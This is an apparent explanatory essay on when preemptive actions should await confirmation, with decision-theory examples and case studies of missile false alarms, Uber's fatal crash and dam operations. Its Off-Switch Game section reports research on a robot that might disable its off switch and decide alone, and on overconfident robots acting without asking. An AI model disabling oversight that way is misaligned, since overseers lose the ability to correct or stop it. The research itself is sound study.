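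## When should a preemptive action wait for confirmation?

Many of the robot monitors' resets ended runs that would have succeeded. Waiting for more evidence would have prevented some of these resets, but a robot that is about to break something may break it during the wait. Whether to wait depends on how likely the predicted event is, how much harm it would do, how serious the precaution's drawbacks are, and how much of the harm a delay would make unavoidable.

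### Acting or doing nothing

Suppose a river may flood a warehouse tonight. A flood would ruin stock worth $100,000, and for $10,000 the manager can have a crew move all of it upstairs. Let *p* be the probability of a flood, *L* the loss it would cause and *C* the cost of the action that prevents it. Moving the stock costs *C* whether or not the flood comes, while doing nothing costs *pL* on average. So moving it is better if

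*p* > *C* / *L*,

which here means a chance above 10%. Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather model, cites Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977) for it and notes that the ratio *C*/*L* is enough to describe a user's decision problem. A neighbour who would pay the same crew to protect stock worth $20,000 should act only if the chance is above 50%. The failure rate above which a critic helps an AI agent is a threshold of the same kind, with disrupted successes as the cost.

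If the action prevents only part of the loss, *L* should be that part. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) applies this to ice on power lines, where crews who set out early can prevent some of the damage. If sending a crew costs $50,000 and would prevent $400,000 of damage, the threshold is 12.5%. In the paper's own example, the expected cost was $51,913 when acting on the forecasts, $69,064 when relying only on how often ice usually forms, and $39,055 with perfect foresight.

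### The price of waiting

Now suppose that a gauge upstream will soon show for certain whether the flood is coming. By then the crew will have less time, and a share λ of the loss will have become unavoidable. If there is no flood, the manager pays nothing. If there is one, the manager pays the crew and also loses λ*L*. The average cost of waiting is therefore *p*(*C* + λ*L*), which is less than *C* if

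λ < *C*(1 − *p*) / (*pL*).

With a 30% chance of a flood, waiting costs less on average than moving the stock at once if it makes less than about 23% of the loss unavoidable. At 10%, waiting costs $6,000 on average, compared with $10,000 for moving the stock at once. At 30%, it costs $12,000, so the manager should call the crew now. If another 5% of the loss becomes unavoidable every hour, the manager can wait about four hours and 40 minutes.

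| Chance of a flood | Largest share of the loss worth risking |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.40 |
| 30% | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.01 |

Below 10%, the manager wouldn't move the stock on the forecast alone, so the alternative to waiting is doing nothing. Checking the gauge is then worthwhile if the crew could still save more than the check costs.

The vending-machine models that restocked too early faced a much easier choice, because for them λ was close to zero.

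*Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) separates the harm of delay from the benefit of information. It defines the expected cost of delayed action as the value of the best action now minus the value of the best action later, given the same evidence. If λ is 0.1, moving the stock later without checking the gauge would cost $13,000 on average, which is $3,000 more than moving it now. The reading saves $7,000 on average, because 70% of the time the manager doesn't have to pay the crew, so it is better to wait for it. If λ is 0.3, the delay costs $9,000 and the reading still saves only $7,000, so it is better to move the stock now.

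### When the confirmation may be wrong

Suppose the gauge gives a false warning 5% of the time when no flood is coming, and also misses some real floods. With λ at 0.1, waiting for the gauge is better than moving the stock at once only if the gauge detects at least 85% of floods. If it detects 80%, waiting costs $11,150 on average. A gauge that rarely gives false warnings may still not be worth waiting for, because a missed flood costs ten times as much as a false warning.

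Often the only confirmation available is another forecast. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, consider the organizer of a Saturday event, who would lose *L* if the weather turned out bad. The organizer can cancel on Thursday at a cost of *C*₂, or wait for Friday's forecast and cancel then at a higher cost, *C*₁. Let *p*′ be the chance that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to make the organizer cancel, and *p̂* the chance of bad weather if the event goes ahead. Cancelling on Thursday is better if

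*C*₂ < *p*′*C*₁ + (1 − *p*′)*p̂L*.

Suppose *L* is 100, *C*₂ is 10, and Thursday's forecast gives a 30% chance of bad weather. Friday's forecast has a one-in-three chance of being 80% and a two-in-three chance of being 5%. (These should average 30%, because a forecaster who expects to raise the figure tomorrow ought to raise it today.) If cancelling on Friday costs 15, waiting costs 8.3 on average, so the organizer should wait. If it costs 25, waiting costs 11.7 on average, so the organizer should cancel on Thursday. Someone who just applied the cost-loss rule on Thursday would cancel in both cases.

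Jewson and colleagues tested this method on 2,760 summer days of temperature forecasts for Stockholm. They compared it with always using the earlier forecast, always waiting for the later one, and applying the cost-loss rule to each forecast in turn. Their method did best overall, but applying the cost-loss rule to each forecast did better at a few settings. They attribute those exceptions to noise in a limited sample.

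The method requires the agent to know how much its forecast is likely to change. If no plausible new forecast would lead to a different action, there is no point in waiting for one.

### Why rare events need more than one alarm

Suppose a factory has a gas leak on one day in 10,000. A sensor sounds on 99% of days with a leak and on 1% of days without one. Over a million days, it would sound on about 99 of the 100 days with a leak and on about 9,999 days without one, so the chance of a leak after one alarm is only about 1%.

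If a second sensor made mistakes independently of the first, it would also sound on about 98 of the 99 days with a leak, but on only about 100 of the 9,999 days without one. Two alarms therefore raise the chance of a leak to about 50%, and a third independent alarm raises it to about 99%, because each alarm multiplies the odds by 99. How many alarms the factory should wait for depends on how much harm an evacuation would do compared with a leak. If evacuating would do a thousandth as much harm, a 1% chance of a leak is reason enough to evacuate.

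In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) explain when multiplying odds is correct. The reports must be calibrated and start from the same base rate, which is how common the event is before any alarm. The evidence behind them must also be independent, both on days with a leak and on days without one.

An agent that receives probabilities instead of alarms must also avoid counting the base rate twice. If the base rate of leaks is 1 in 10,000 and two sensors each report a 1% chance of a leak, multiplying their odds gives about 1 in 10,000, which is no higher than the base rate. Dividing that result by the base-rate odds corrects the error and gives odds of about 1 to 1, or a 50% chance of a leak.

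The evidence from several alarms doesn't multiply in this way when their false alarms can share a cause. Suppose fumes from a cleaning solvent sometimes set off every sensor in the building. The table shows the chance of a leak after one, two or three alarms, depending on how many of each sensor's false alarms come from the solvent.

| Alarms | None from solvent | A tenth from solvent | Half from solvent |
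|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 50% | 8% | 2% |
| 3 | 99% | 9% | 2% |

A third alarm barely changes the chance in the last two columns because the solvent would have set off the third sensor too. If the factory should evacuate when the chance is above 10%, two alarms are not enough even if only a tenth of false alarms come from a shared cause.

AI models that check each other have a similar problem. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation φ of 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that *k* correlated ones are worth is

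*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

This gives 2.2 for the nine models, and adding more similar models could never raise it above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the shared errors may have been defensible answers, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

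*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions. But this measure exaggerates how much the models share. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to have more correlated errors.

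### Gathering evidence until it is enough

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, proposed collecting observations until the evidence is strong enough to choose, rather than fixing their number in advance. For each observation, the agent calculates how many times more likely that observation is if the event is coming than if it isn't, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. It acts if the total rises above an upper limit and decides not to act if the total falls below a lower one. In the factory, each alarm adds 4.6 and each silent sensor subtracts 4.6, so an alarm and a silence cancel out. The limits depend on what rates of needless action and missed events are acceptable.

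Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than Wald's sequential test. But the evidence thresholds in Wald's test stay fixed, and an agent may have limited time. Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing Under Stochastic Deadlines*, show that with many kinds of uncertain deadline, an agent should require steadily less evidence as time passes.

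The deadline can also depend on what the agent is trying to find out. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori et al., 2025) gives the example of an employer interviewing a job applicant whom a competitor may hire first. Strong applicants tend to be hired sooner, so waiting does the most harm when the applicant is worth hiring.

Floods may follow the same pattern if the largest ones also rise fastest. Suppose half of floods would cause a $50,000 loss and waiting makes 5% of it unavoidable, while the other half would cause a $150,000 loss and waiting makes 35% of it unavoidable. The average loss is $100,000 and the average λ is 0.2. With these averages and a 30% chance of a flood, the manager would estimate the cost of waiting at $9,000 and decide to wait. The correct estimate is $11,250, so the manager should move the stock at once.

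### Which choice is irreversible?

The manager can't recover the crew's fee after a false alarm. Suppose the warehouse could instead use $10,000 of flood barriers, which the shop will partly refund if they are returned unused. With a 30% chance of a flood and λ at 0.1, buying the barriers now is better than waiting if the refund is more than 57% of the price. An agent therefore needs less confirmation for an action that it can undo with little loss.

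Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974) introduced the idea for environmental decisions such as whether to develop wild land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument. If the future benefit of developing is *B* and that of preserving is 0, the option value is

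E[max(*B*, 0)] − max(E[*B*], 0),

where E means the average over what might happen. The first term is the value of waiting if the owner learns *B* before choosing, and the second is its value if the owner learns nothing. The difference can't be negative, because an owner can always ignore new information.

Suppose building on a marsh would earn 5 this year and then be worth either 60 or −40, with equal chances, and the owner will know which by next year. Building now is worth 15 on average. Waiting is worth 30 on average, because the owner will build only if the value is 60. An owner who overlooked the chance to learn would value waiting at only 10 and build now. The option value is the difference between the two values of waiting, which is 20.

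Fisher notes that this value depends on both learning something and being free to act on it. He also argues that it is equivalent to the option value that Dixit and Pindyck defined for business investments. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning for someone who preserves the land from the net value of preserving it. In the marsh example these are 20 and 15, and the difference is the 5 the owner gives up this year by waiting. The owner should use the net figure to decide whether to wait.

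Waiting can also cause irreversible losses, so option value, the benefit of keeping choices open, is not always a reason to wait. A marsh left alone will still be there next year, but stock left in a warehouse before a possible flood may be under water by morning. The OECD notes that both the benefits and the costs of a policy may be irreversible. A government that delays pollution controls keeps its money but may lose an ecosystem, while one that acts may be left with equipment that has no other use. The warehouse manager risks an unrecoverable fee by acting and unrecoverable stock by waiting, so the decision depends on the size and likelihood of each loss.

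### Asking a person

A person can also confirm or veto an action. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to benefit a person but is uncertain how much an action would help. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Asking a person who always judges correctly is worth 6 on average, because the robot never takes the action when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by asking such a person, however confident it is, because the answer gives it information without reducing the value of the action.

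If the person is wrong with probability *e*, asking is worth 6 − 14*e*, which falls to zero when the person errs about 43% of the time. A robot with more confidence in the action should tolerate fewer errors. If the chance of a good result is 0.9, asking is better than acting at once only if the person errs less than 18% of the time. With a chance of 0.99, the limit is about 2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

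An overconfident robot may act when it should ask. Suppose the true chance of a good result is 0.6 but the robot estimates it at 0.99, and the person errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates that acting at once is worth 9.7 and asking 9.4, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth −2 and asking 5.3. Designers could make the robot less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

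The game does not account for the person's time or any delay. If the person errs 10% of the time, asking gains 4.6 in the original example, so asking is worthwhile only if the time and delay reduce the payoff by less than 4.6. In the game, the person is also the robot's only source of information about the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might have a reason to disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

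The game's model of human error is also disputed. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reformulates it as a game in which the robot doesn't know the person's preferences. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that this version models an irrational person as someone who tries to get the worst result. Real people's mistakes are more likely to come from haste or missing information. A person who sees only the agent's forecast may approve a bad action for the same reason the agent proposed it.

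Sometimes an agent needs approval even if its forecast is certain, for example to spend someone's money. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, give three reasons for an AI agent to pause: it lacks a required input, it can't verify the current state, or it lacks authority for the action. They also argue that common benchmarks discourage pausing. Some web-agent tests give a zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. In cost-loss terms, such a test leaves the harm out of *L*, so an agent trained to maximize its score has no reason to wait.

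### Where does the probability come from?

All these rules take *p* as given, but an agent often calculates it with the same model whose mistakes the confirmation is supposed to catch. Past records may not help much with rare events. If gas leaks occur on one day in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the chance of a leak after two independent alarms is 9%, not 50%. Ten years of factory records couldn't show which base rate was right.

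A rough estimate of *p* is sometimes enough. Under the rule for perfect confirmation, the manager should wait if *p* is below *C*/(*C* + λ*L*). With λ at 0.1 this threshold is 50%, so the manager should wait whether the true chance is 5% or 45%. A manager with no idea of *p* can still compare the worst cases. If the flood comes, waiting costs λ*L* more than acting at once, and if it doesn't, acting costs *C* more than waiting.

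An agent can also compare its expected costs with its actual costs. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) calls a forecast decision-calibrated if the two match, but treats it as good only if the actual costs are also low. The second condition is needed because moving the stock costs $10,000 whether or not the river floods, so a manager who overestimated every risk and always called the crew would have perfectly matched costs despite using poor probabilities.

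*Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) proposes that the forecaster offer bets instead of stating a probability. Suppose it costs 35 cents to buy a bet that pays $1 if the river floods, and 75 cents to buy one that pays $1 if it doesn't. The prices add up to $1.10, so they aren't probabilities. A manager who can insure the stock at the first price should compare 0.35 directly with *C*/*L*, without first scaling the two prices to add up to 1. This lets the manager decide without knowing *p*, but whoever sells the bets bears the risk that the model is wrong.

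## How have confirmation rules worked in practice?

The people who wrote the confirmation rules for missile warning, self-driving test cars and dams had to decide how much evidence to require without knowing the relevant probabilities well. Investigators and courts have since examined what happened under those rules during false alarms, late predictions and real floods.

### Two kinds of sensor for a missile attack

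A missile warning system has to predict a nuclear explosion at most about half an hour ahead. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a US Senate investigation, explains how the American system checked such a prediction. Satellites looked for the infrared light of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Military planners call this dual phenomenology. A hot spot that causes a false infrared detection shouldn't also produce a radar track, so the radar signal adds much more evidence than a second infrared signal would.

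A land-based Soviet missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, but one launched from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner. On 3 October 1979, a radar misidentified an old rocket body falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. The Pentagon called William Odom, a White House military assistant, at 4 a.m. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom later said the call made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

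The checks had three levels. Duty officers first compared their data in a missile display conference. If the commander of NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. From January 1979 to June 1980 there were 147 display conferences about possible threats to North America, four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conferences.

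Some precautions didn't require these checks. Bomber crews started their engines at any indication of an attack, because bombers on the ground would have had only minutes to escape. Unlike launching a missile, starting the engines was reversible.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the incident in a memo to President Carter that accompanies Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Officers at two other command posts noticed inconsistencies within a minute, and Brown wrote that the threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*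 puts NORAD's own assessment at eight minutes.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that by then ten fighters had taken off because of the alarm, as had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff couldn't reproduce the exact failure and didn't know whether a person or a computer had caused it. The officers could reject the alarm without knowing its cause because they had sensor data that the fault hadn't affected.

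The next alarms came from a message meant to show that communications were working. NORAD sent it continuously to the other command posts in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In 1980 a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, reports that on 28 May a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted.

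On 3 June the same display showed two missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes, the crews had orders to start their engines. Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD, whose screens were clear because their data travelled by another route. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen also showed 200 missiles, and soon after, 220 that had supposedly landed.

Hart and Goldwater found all the command posts recognized the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern and different posts were shown different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference automatically triggered further precautions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack. The bomber alert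 ended 33 minutes after the first false display, by which time a real land-based missile would have arrived.

Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The error returned, a new program meant to catch it failed, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

The military then tightened the rule for alerting bombers too. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a briefing paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, records that Strategic Air Command would no longer alert the bombers until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or data arrived directly from the sensors. The new rule would have prevented both June alerts, but in a real attack it would leave the crews less time to escape.

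### Petrov and the satellites that agreed

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the centre that checked such warnings, had to advise his superiors. According to Chatham House, a British policy institute, he looked at readings from other satellites in the same system, which matched the warning, and the console gave the warning the highest reliability rating.

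Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the likely cause was sunlight. The satellite, the sun and an American missile base in Montana had lined up so that high clouds could reflect sunlight toward the satellite. If the error depended on one satellite's position, it isn't obvious why other satellites would have shown the same thing, so one of these accounts may be incomplete. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite with a very different viewing angle. At any moment, at least one of the two would have a view free of such reflections.

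Radar would have been better confirmation, but it would have come later. Forden and colleagues estimate that Soviet radars gave at most 15 minutes' warning, while the satellites could give about 30. So even in a real attack, the radars would have shown nothing for the first half. Petrov still counted the lack of radar evidence against the alarm, along with his belief that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was unreliable. He reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds that the attack was real at about even.

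Chatham House stresses the role of chance. Petrov was covering for a sick colleague, and his engineering background probably made him more sceptical of the computer. But the formal checks available to him had supported the warning, so his judgment added something they lacked.

Petrov was not necessarily the only barrier to war. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, in which case other officers could also have questioned them. Chatham House reports that the Soviet policy was probably to launch under attack, not on a warning alone. A mistake by Petrov might have led to a preliminary command that readied the forces for a launch order, but nobody can say what would have happened next.

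### Did confirmation prevent a war?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June 1980 alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had correctly evaluated the bad data. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, says that the recent false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis". A false alarm can frighten the other side without leading to a launch, so both can be true. After the 1979 incident, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Even precautions that one side can easily reverse may look to the other like preparations for an attack, and this can start reciprocal fear.

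The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 provide the strongest case for confirmation. The false data entered after the sensors, so officers could catch the error by checking the sensors separately. But the officers also used their judgment about what a real attack would look like, so we can't tell from the record how well the sensor rule would have worked alone.

The record is also small. These accounts describe six false alarms, three of them caused by the same chip. Even if all six had been independent, the absence of a war would rule out only a chance of war above 39% per alarm, with 95% confidence. Counting all 147 display conferences lowers that limit to 2% per conference, which would still be intolerable with 78 such conferences a year.

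Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarizes, argues that the same errors could have been more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. One of the four threat assessment conferences did in fact follow a Soviet training exercise, in which four missiles were launched and one appeared to have a path that might reach the United States.

Because no attack came, the record contains no evidence of how often the rules would have rejected a true warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have recognized a real attack that began amid stray data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would cause people to ignore a real one.

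The value of confirmation also depends on what would be lost by waiting for it. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher, calculates that a 30-minute missile flight leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for detection, reporting and the president's decision, after subtracting the time needed to launch. Firing back within that time would mainly save weapons that the attack might destroy, since it wouldn't stop the missiles already on their way. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, cite simulations in which hundreds of American land-based missiles survive a first strike. If that is right, waiting would lose a much smaller share of these weapons than the short flight time suggests.

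Falcone and colleagues propose that a president be able to order a delayed strike after a warning and cancel it if the warning proves false. This would protect against losing the president or the communications before confirmation arrived. They acknowledge that it would also create a new risk, since an attacker could fake a convincing warning and then cut the communications needed to cancel the strike.

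A warning can be reliable enough to justify one action but not another. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*, examines American rules from 2011 that set two standards for data from the same satellites. Warnings of an attack on North America had to be unambiguous. For warnings to troops within reach of shorter-range missiles, the rules prioritized speed and allowed more false reports, because those missiles arrive sooner and the troops mainly use the warnings to protect themselves, and taking shelter needlessly does little harm.

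These choices still arise today. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes China's development of a system that could launch a counterstrike before an enemy's first missiles land. This would expose China to similar false alarms.

### One second in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the software's confirmation rule for emergencies. If preventing a collision would take harder or more sudden braking than the software allowed, the software held back its planned braking for one second. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the human operator could take over. Uber told investigators it had added the pause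 because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres.

The table combines the automation report with the NTSB's final report on the crash.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown object, which the software treats as stationary |
| 4.2 | The software changes the classification to "vehicle" |
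| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The software classifies her as unknown and partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent |
| 0.2 | The one-second pause runs out |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 39 mph |

The software had more than five seconds of data but kept discarding part of it. Each time it changed the object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict a path, so it repeatedly treated a woman who was moving steadily across the road as stationary. Wald's method would instead have added each observation to a running total of evidence.

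The failure to predict her path probably mattered more than the pause, which got most of the blame in popular accounts. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², but it took 1.4 seconds to reach that maximum because it limited how fast the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds at that speed. If the software had predicted her path more than 2.1 seconds before impact, it could have stopped the car without an emergency.

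By 1.2 seconds before impact, braking could no longer prevent the crash. If the car was then travelling at about 43 mph, braking at once within the software's limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph, while braking at once at the full 7 m/s² would have reduced it to about 17 mph. The limit on sudden braking therefore did more harm in this crash than the pause.

The rule's deeper flaw was that it applied only when the braking the software was allowed to use was already too weak to avoid a collision. If the hazard was real and stayed in the car's path, it would be even harder to avoid a second later. The software would then sound a warning and slow the car gently, because its designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The pause could filter out false alarms, but when the hazard was real, it usually left the operator as the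 only effective protection.

The operator, who was supposed to confirm the hazard, was watching a television programme on a phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it, so she had no evidence of the hazard until it was too late. Uber had recently cut the operators in each car from two to one, and Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was inactive while Uber's system was driving.

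According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That would have left ample time to stop, but the figure was the company's own estimate for a crash its engineers had already studied. Uber also allowed the software to brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash, and put a second operator back in its cars. We can't tell from one crash how many needless emergency stops the original pause had prevented, or whether a shorter pause would have been worthwhile.

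### Cars that brake for nothing

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints that their automatic brakes had engaged with nothing in the way. A sudden stop can cause a collision with the car behind, and a driver who experiences several may switch the system off.

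The regulator's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking includes tests for both missed and unnecessary braking. New cars must brake for other vehicles and for pedestrians, including pedestrians in the dark. They must also pass two tests in which they should not brake, one driving over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks and the other passing between two parked cars. A car fails these two tests if the automatic system adds more than 0.25 g of braking, about a third of the maximum that Uber's software allowed.

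The rule as issued gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply. Their main trade association challenged it in a federal appeals court in January 2025, arguing among other things that its requirements were impractical.

Tests for needless braking give weaker evidence than tests for detecting hazards. If a car stops for a dummy, we know it can detect that hazard under those conditions. But driving past one steel plate and two parked cars without braking is very little evidence of how it will respond to the thousands of bridges, shadows and bends it will pass in a year. A car that braked needlessly once in every 10,000 harmless situations would almost certainly pass both tests, yet its owner might experience several false alarms a year.

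### Waiting for the rain to fall

Dam operators usually have days to decide, but many of their rules ignore forecasts and depend only on water that has already arrived. A manual sets the highest level at which operators may keep the reservoir in each season, leaving the space above it for floods. If a storm fills some of that space, operators must release the water as soon as they safely can.

This rule protects against a forecast that misses a storm, but it can waste water. In December 2012, storms raised Lake Mendocino, a reservoir in northern California, above its winter limit. The operators followed the manual and released the extra water, although no large storm was on the way. The next year was extremely dry, and the lake fell very low.

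In response, the US Army Corps of Engineers, local water managers and scientists tested forecast-informed reservoir operations. Operators could keep some extra water while forecasts showed little risk of a large storm, but had to release it in time if that risk rose. For trials in the winters of 2018–19 and 2019–20, the Corps allowed them to store up to 11,650 acre-feet (about 14 million cubic metres) above the usual limit.

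In 2020, one of the driest years on record there, the lake held about 19% more water at the end of the rainy season than it would have under the old rule, a gain of more than 11,000 acre-feet. This figure depends on calculating what the old rule would have done, which is fairly simple because the operators had measured both the inflow and their own releases.

The trial limited the effect of a bad forecast. At 60 cubic metres a second, for example, releasing all the extra water would take just under three days, so a forecast that is reliable three days ahead is enough. Most of the region's largest floods come from atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that forecasters can often see several days before they reach the coast. A dry winter provides good evidence of how much water the method can save, but little evidence of how it would perform in a rare flood. The result also may not apply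 where sudden thunderstorms cause most floods.

The opposite problem reached the courts after the January 2011 floods in Brisbane, Australia. Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of the city, stores drinking water and has a large space above it to hold floodwater. Early in the storm, its engineers based their releases mainly on rain that had already fallen. More heavy rain then raised the lake so fast that they had to release very large volumes to protect the dam, which added to the flooding downstream.

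Thousands of flood victims joined a class action, arguing that the engineers should have made room earlier by releasing more water based on forecast rain. In November 2019, the Supreme Court of New South Wales agreed that the engineers had been negligent. It found that the dam's manual had required them to take forecasts into account. The court held three parties liable: Seqwater (which owned the dam), SunWater (another state-owned company) and the state of Queensland.

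SunWater and the state settled for A$440 million. Seqwater appealed, and in September 2021 the New South Wales Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the judgment against it, finding that the claimants had not proved negligence.

Neither judgment settles which release policy would have been best. The courts had to decide whether the engineers had met a legal standard of care, and engineers can meet that standard without using the best policy. Judging by this flood alone also makes early release look better than it would across all storms. If the engineers had released a lot of water and the rain had then missed the catchment, they would have flooded low bridges and possibly lost drinking water a few years after a severe drought.

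### Comparing the three

| | Missile launch | Uber's emergency braking | Reservoir releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Up to 30 minutes, sometimes much less | 1.2 seconds once the software recognized the danger | Usually days |
| Can people undo the action? | No, though they can undo a bomber alert | Mostly, unless it causes another collision | No, but they can release water in stages |
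| Independence of the confirming evidence | High for radar and infrared, lower for similar satellites | Low for the software's own check, higher for an attentive operator | High, because gauges measure the rain and the lake |
| Harm from a false alarm | Possibly a nuclear war | A needless sudden stop | Lost water and minor flooding |
| Harm from acting too late | Lost weapons and command posts | A death | A larger flood |

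Whether it makes sense to wait depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as the time available. Missile officers had only minutes, but they had good reason to wait for independent evidence because a mistaken launch would have been catastrophic. The Uber software had about a second, and needless braking would usually have done far less harm than hitting a pedestrian, so it had the weakest reason to wait. Its check also used the same sensors that had already produced a wrong assessment of the hazard.

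Waiting for confirmation is not always the cautious choice at a reservoir. Operators at Wivenhoe released less water early on because they relied on rain that had already fallen, while a similar rule at Lake Mendocino made operators release water they later needed. Whether relying on observed rain leads to too little action or too much depends on what the rule requires when the forecast and the lake level disagree.

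A rule also needs a default for when confirmation doesn't arrive in time. For a missile launch, the safer default is to hold fire, provided that enough weapons would survive to respond later. For a car that may be about to hit someone, the safer default is to brake. Uber's original software instead held back its planned braking for a second and then, because the collision had become unavoidable, began to slow down gently.

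## How can an agent anticipate without depending on its forecasts being right?

A confirmation rule controls whether a preemptive action begins. Designers can also limit the damage if an agent has already acted on a wrong forecast.

### Letting observations correct the plan

The simplest protection is to combine feedforward with feedback, for example by giving the heated-floor house both an outdoor sensor and a thermostat. This requires measuring the result, and it helps only with errors that feedback can still undo. The thermostat cannot remove heat already in the floor.

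Model predictive control builds feedback into the planning itself. Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, describes it as a feedback controller made by repeatedly solving planning problems that each ignore feedback. For example, a controller that keeps a water tank at a target level might go through this loop every hour:

1. It measures the level.
2. It uses its model to predict the level over the next six hours for different sequences of inflow.
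3. It rules out sequences that break a limit, such as the pump's capacity, and picks the one with the smallest total penalty for missing the target.
4. It carries out only the first hour of that sequence.
5. It measures again and makes a new plan, with the horizon moved forward by an hour.

Suppose the tank has a leak of 1 cm an hour that the model leaves out. A controller that carried out a whole day's plan without checking the level would leave it 24 cm too low. One that replans every hour keeps the level within 1 cm of the target but never gets it back there, because each new plan also omits the leak. To fix this, the controller can compare each prediction with the next reading and treat the difference as a lasting disturbance. The level is then back on target after two hours. If the difference was only noise, correcting for all of it repeats the mistake in Deming's funnel, so designers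 often correct for only part of it.

### When replanning causes the failure

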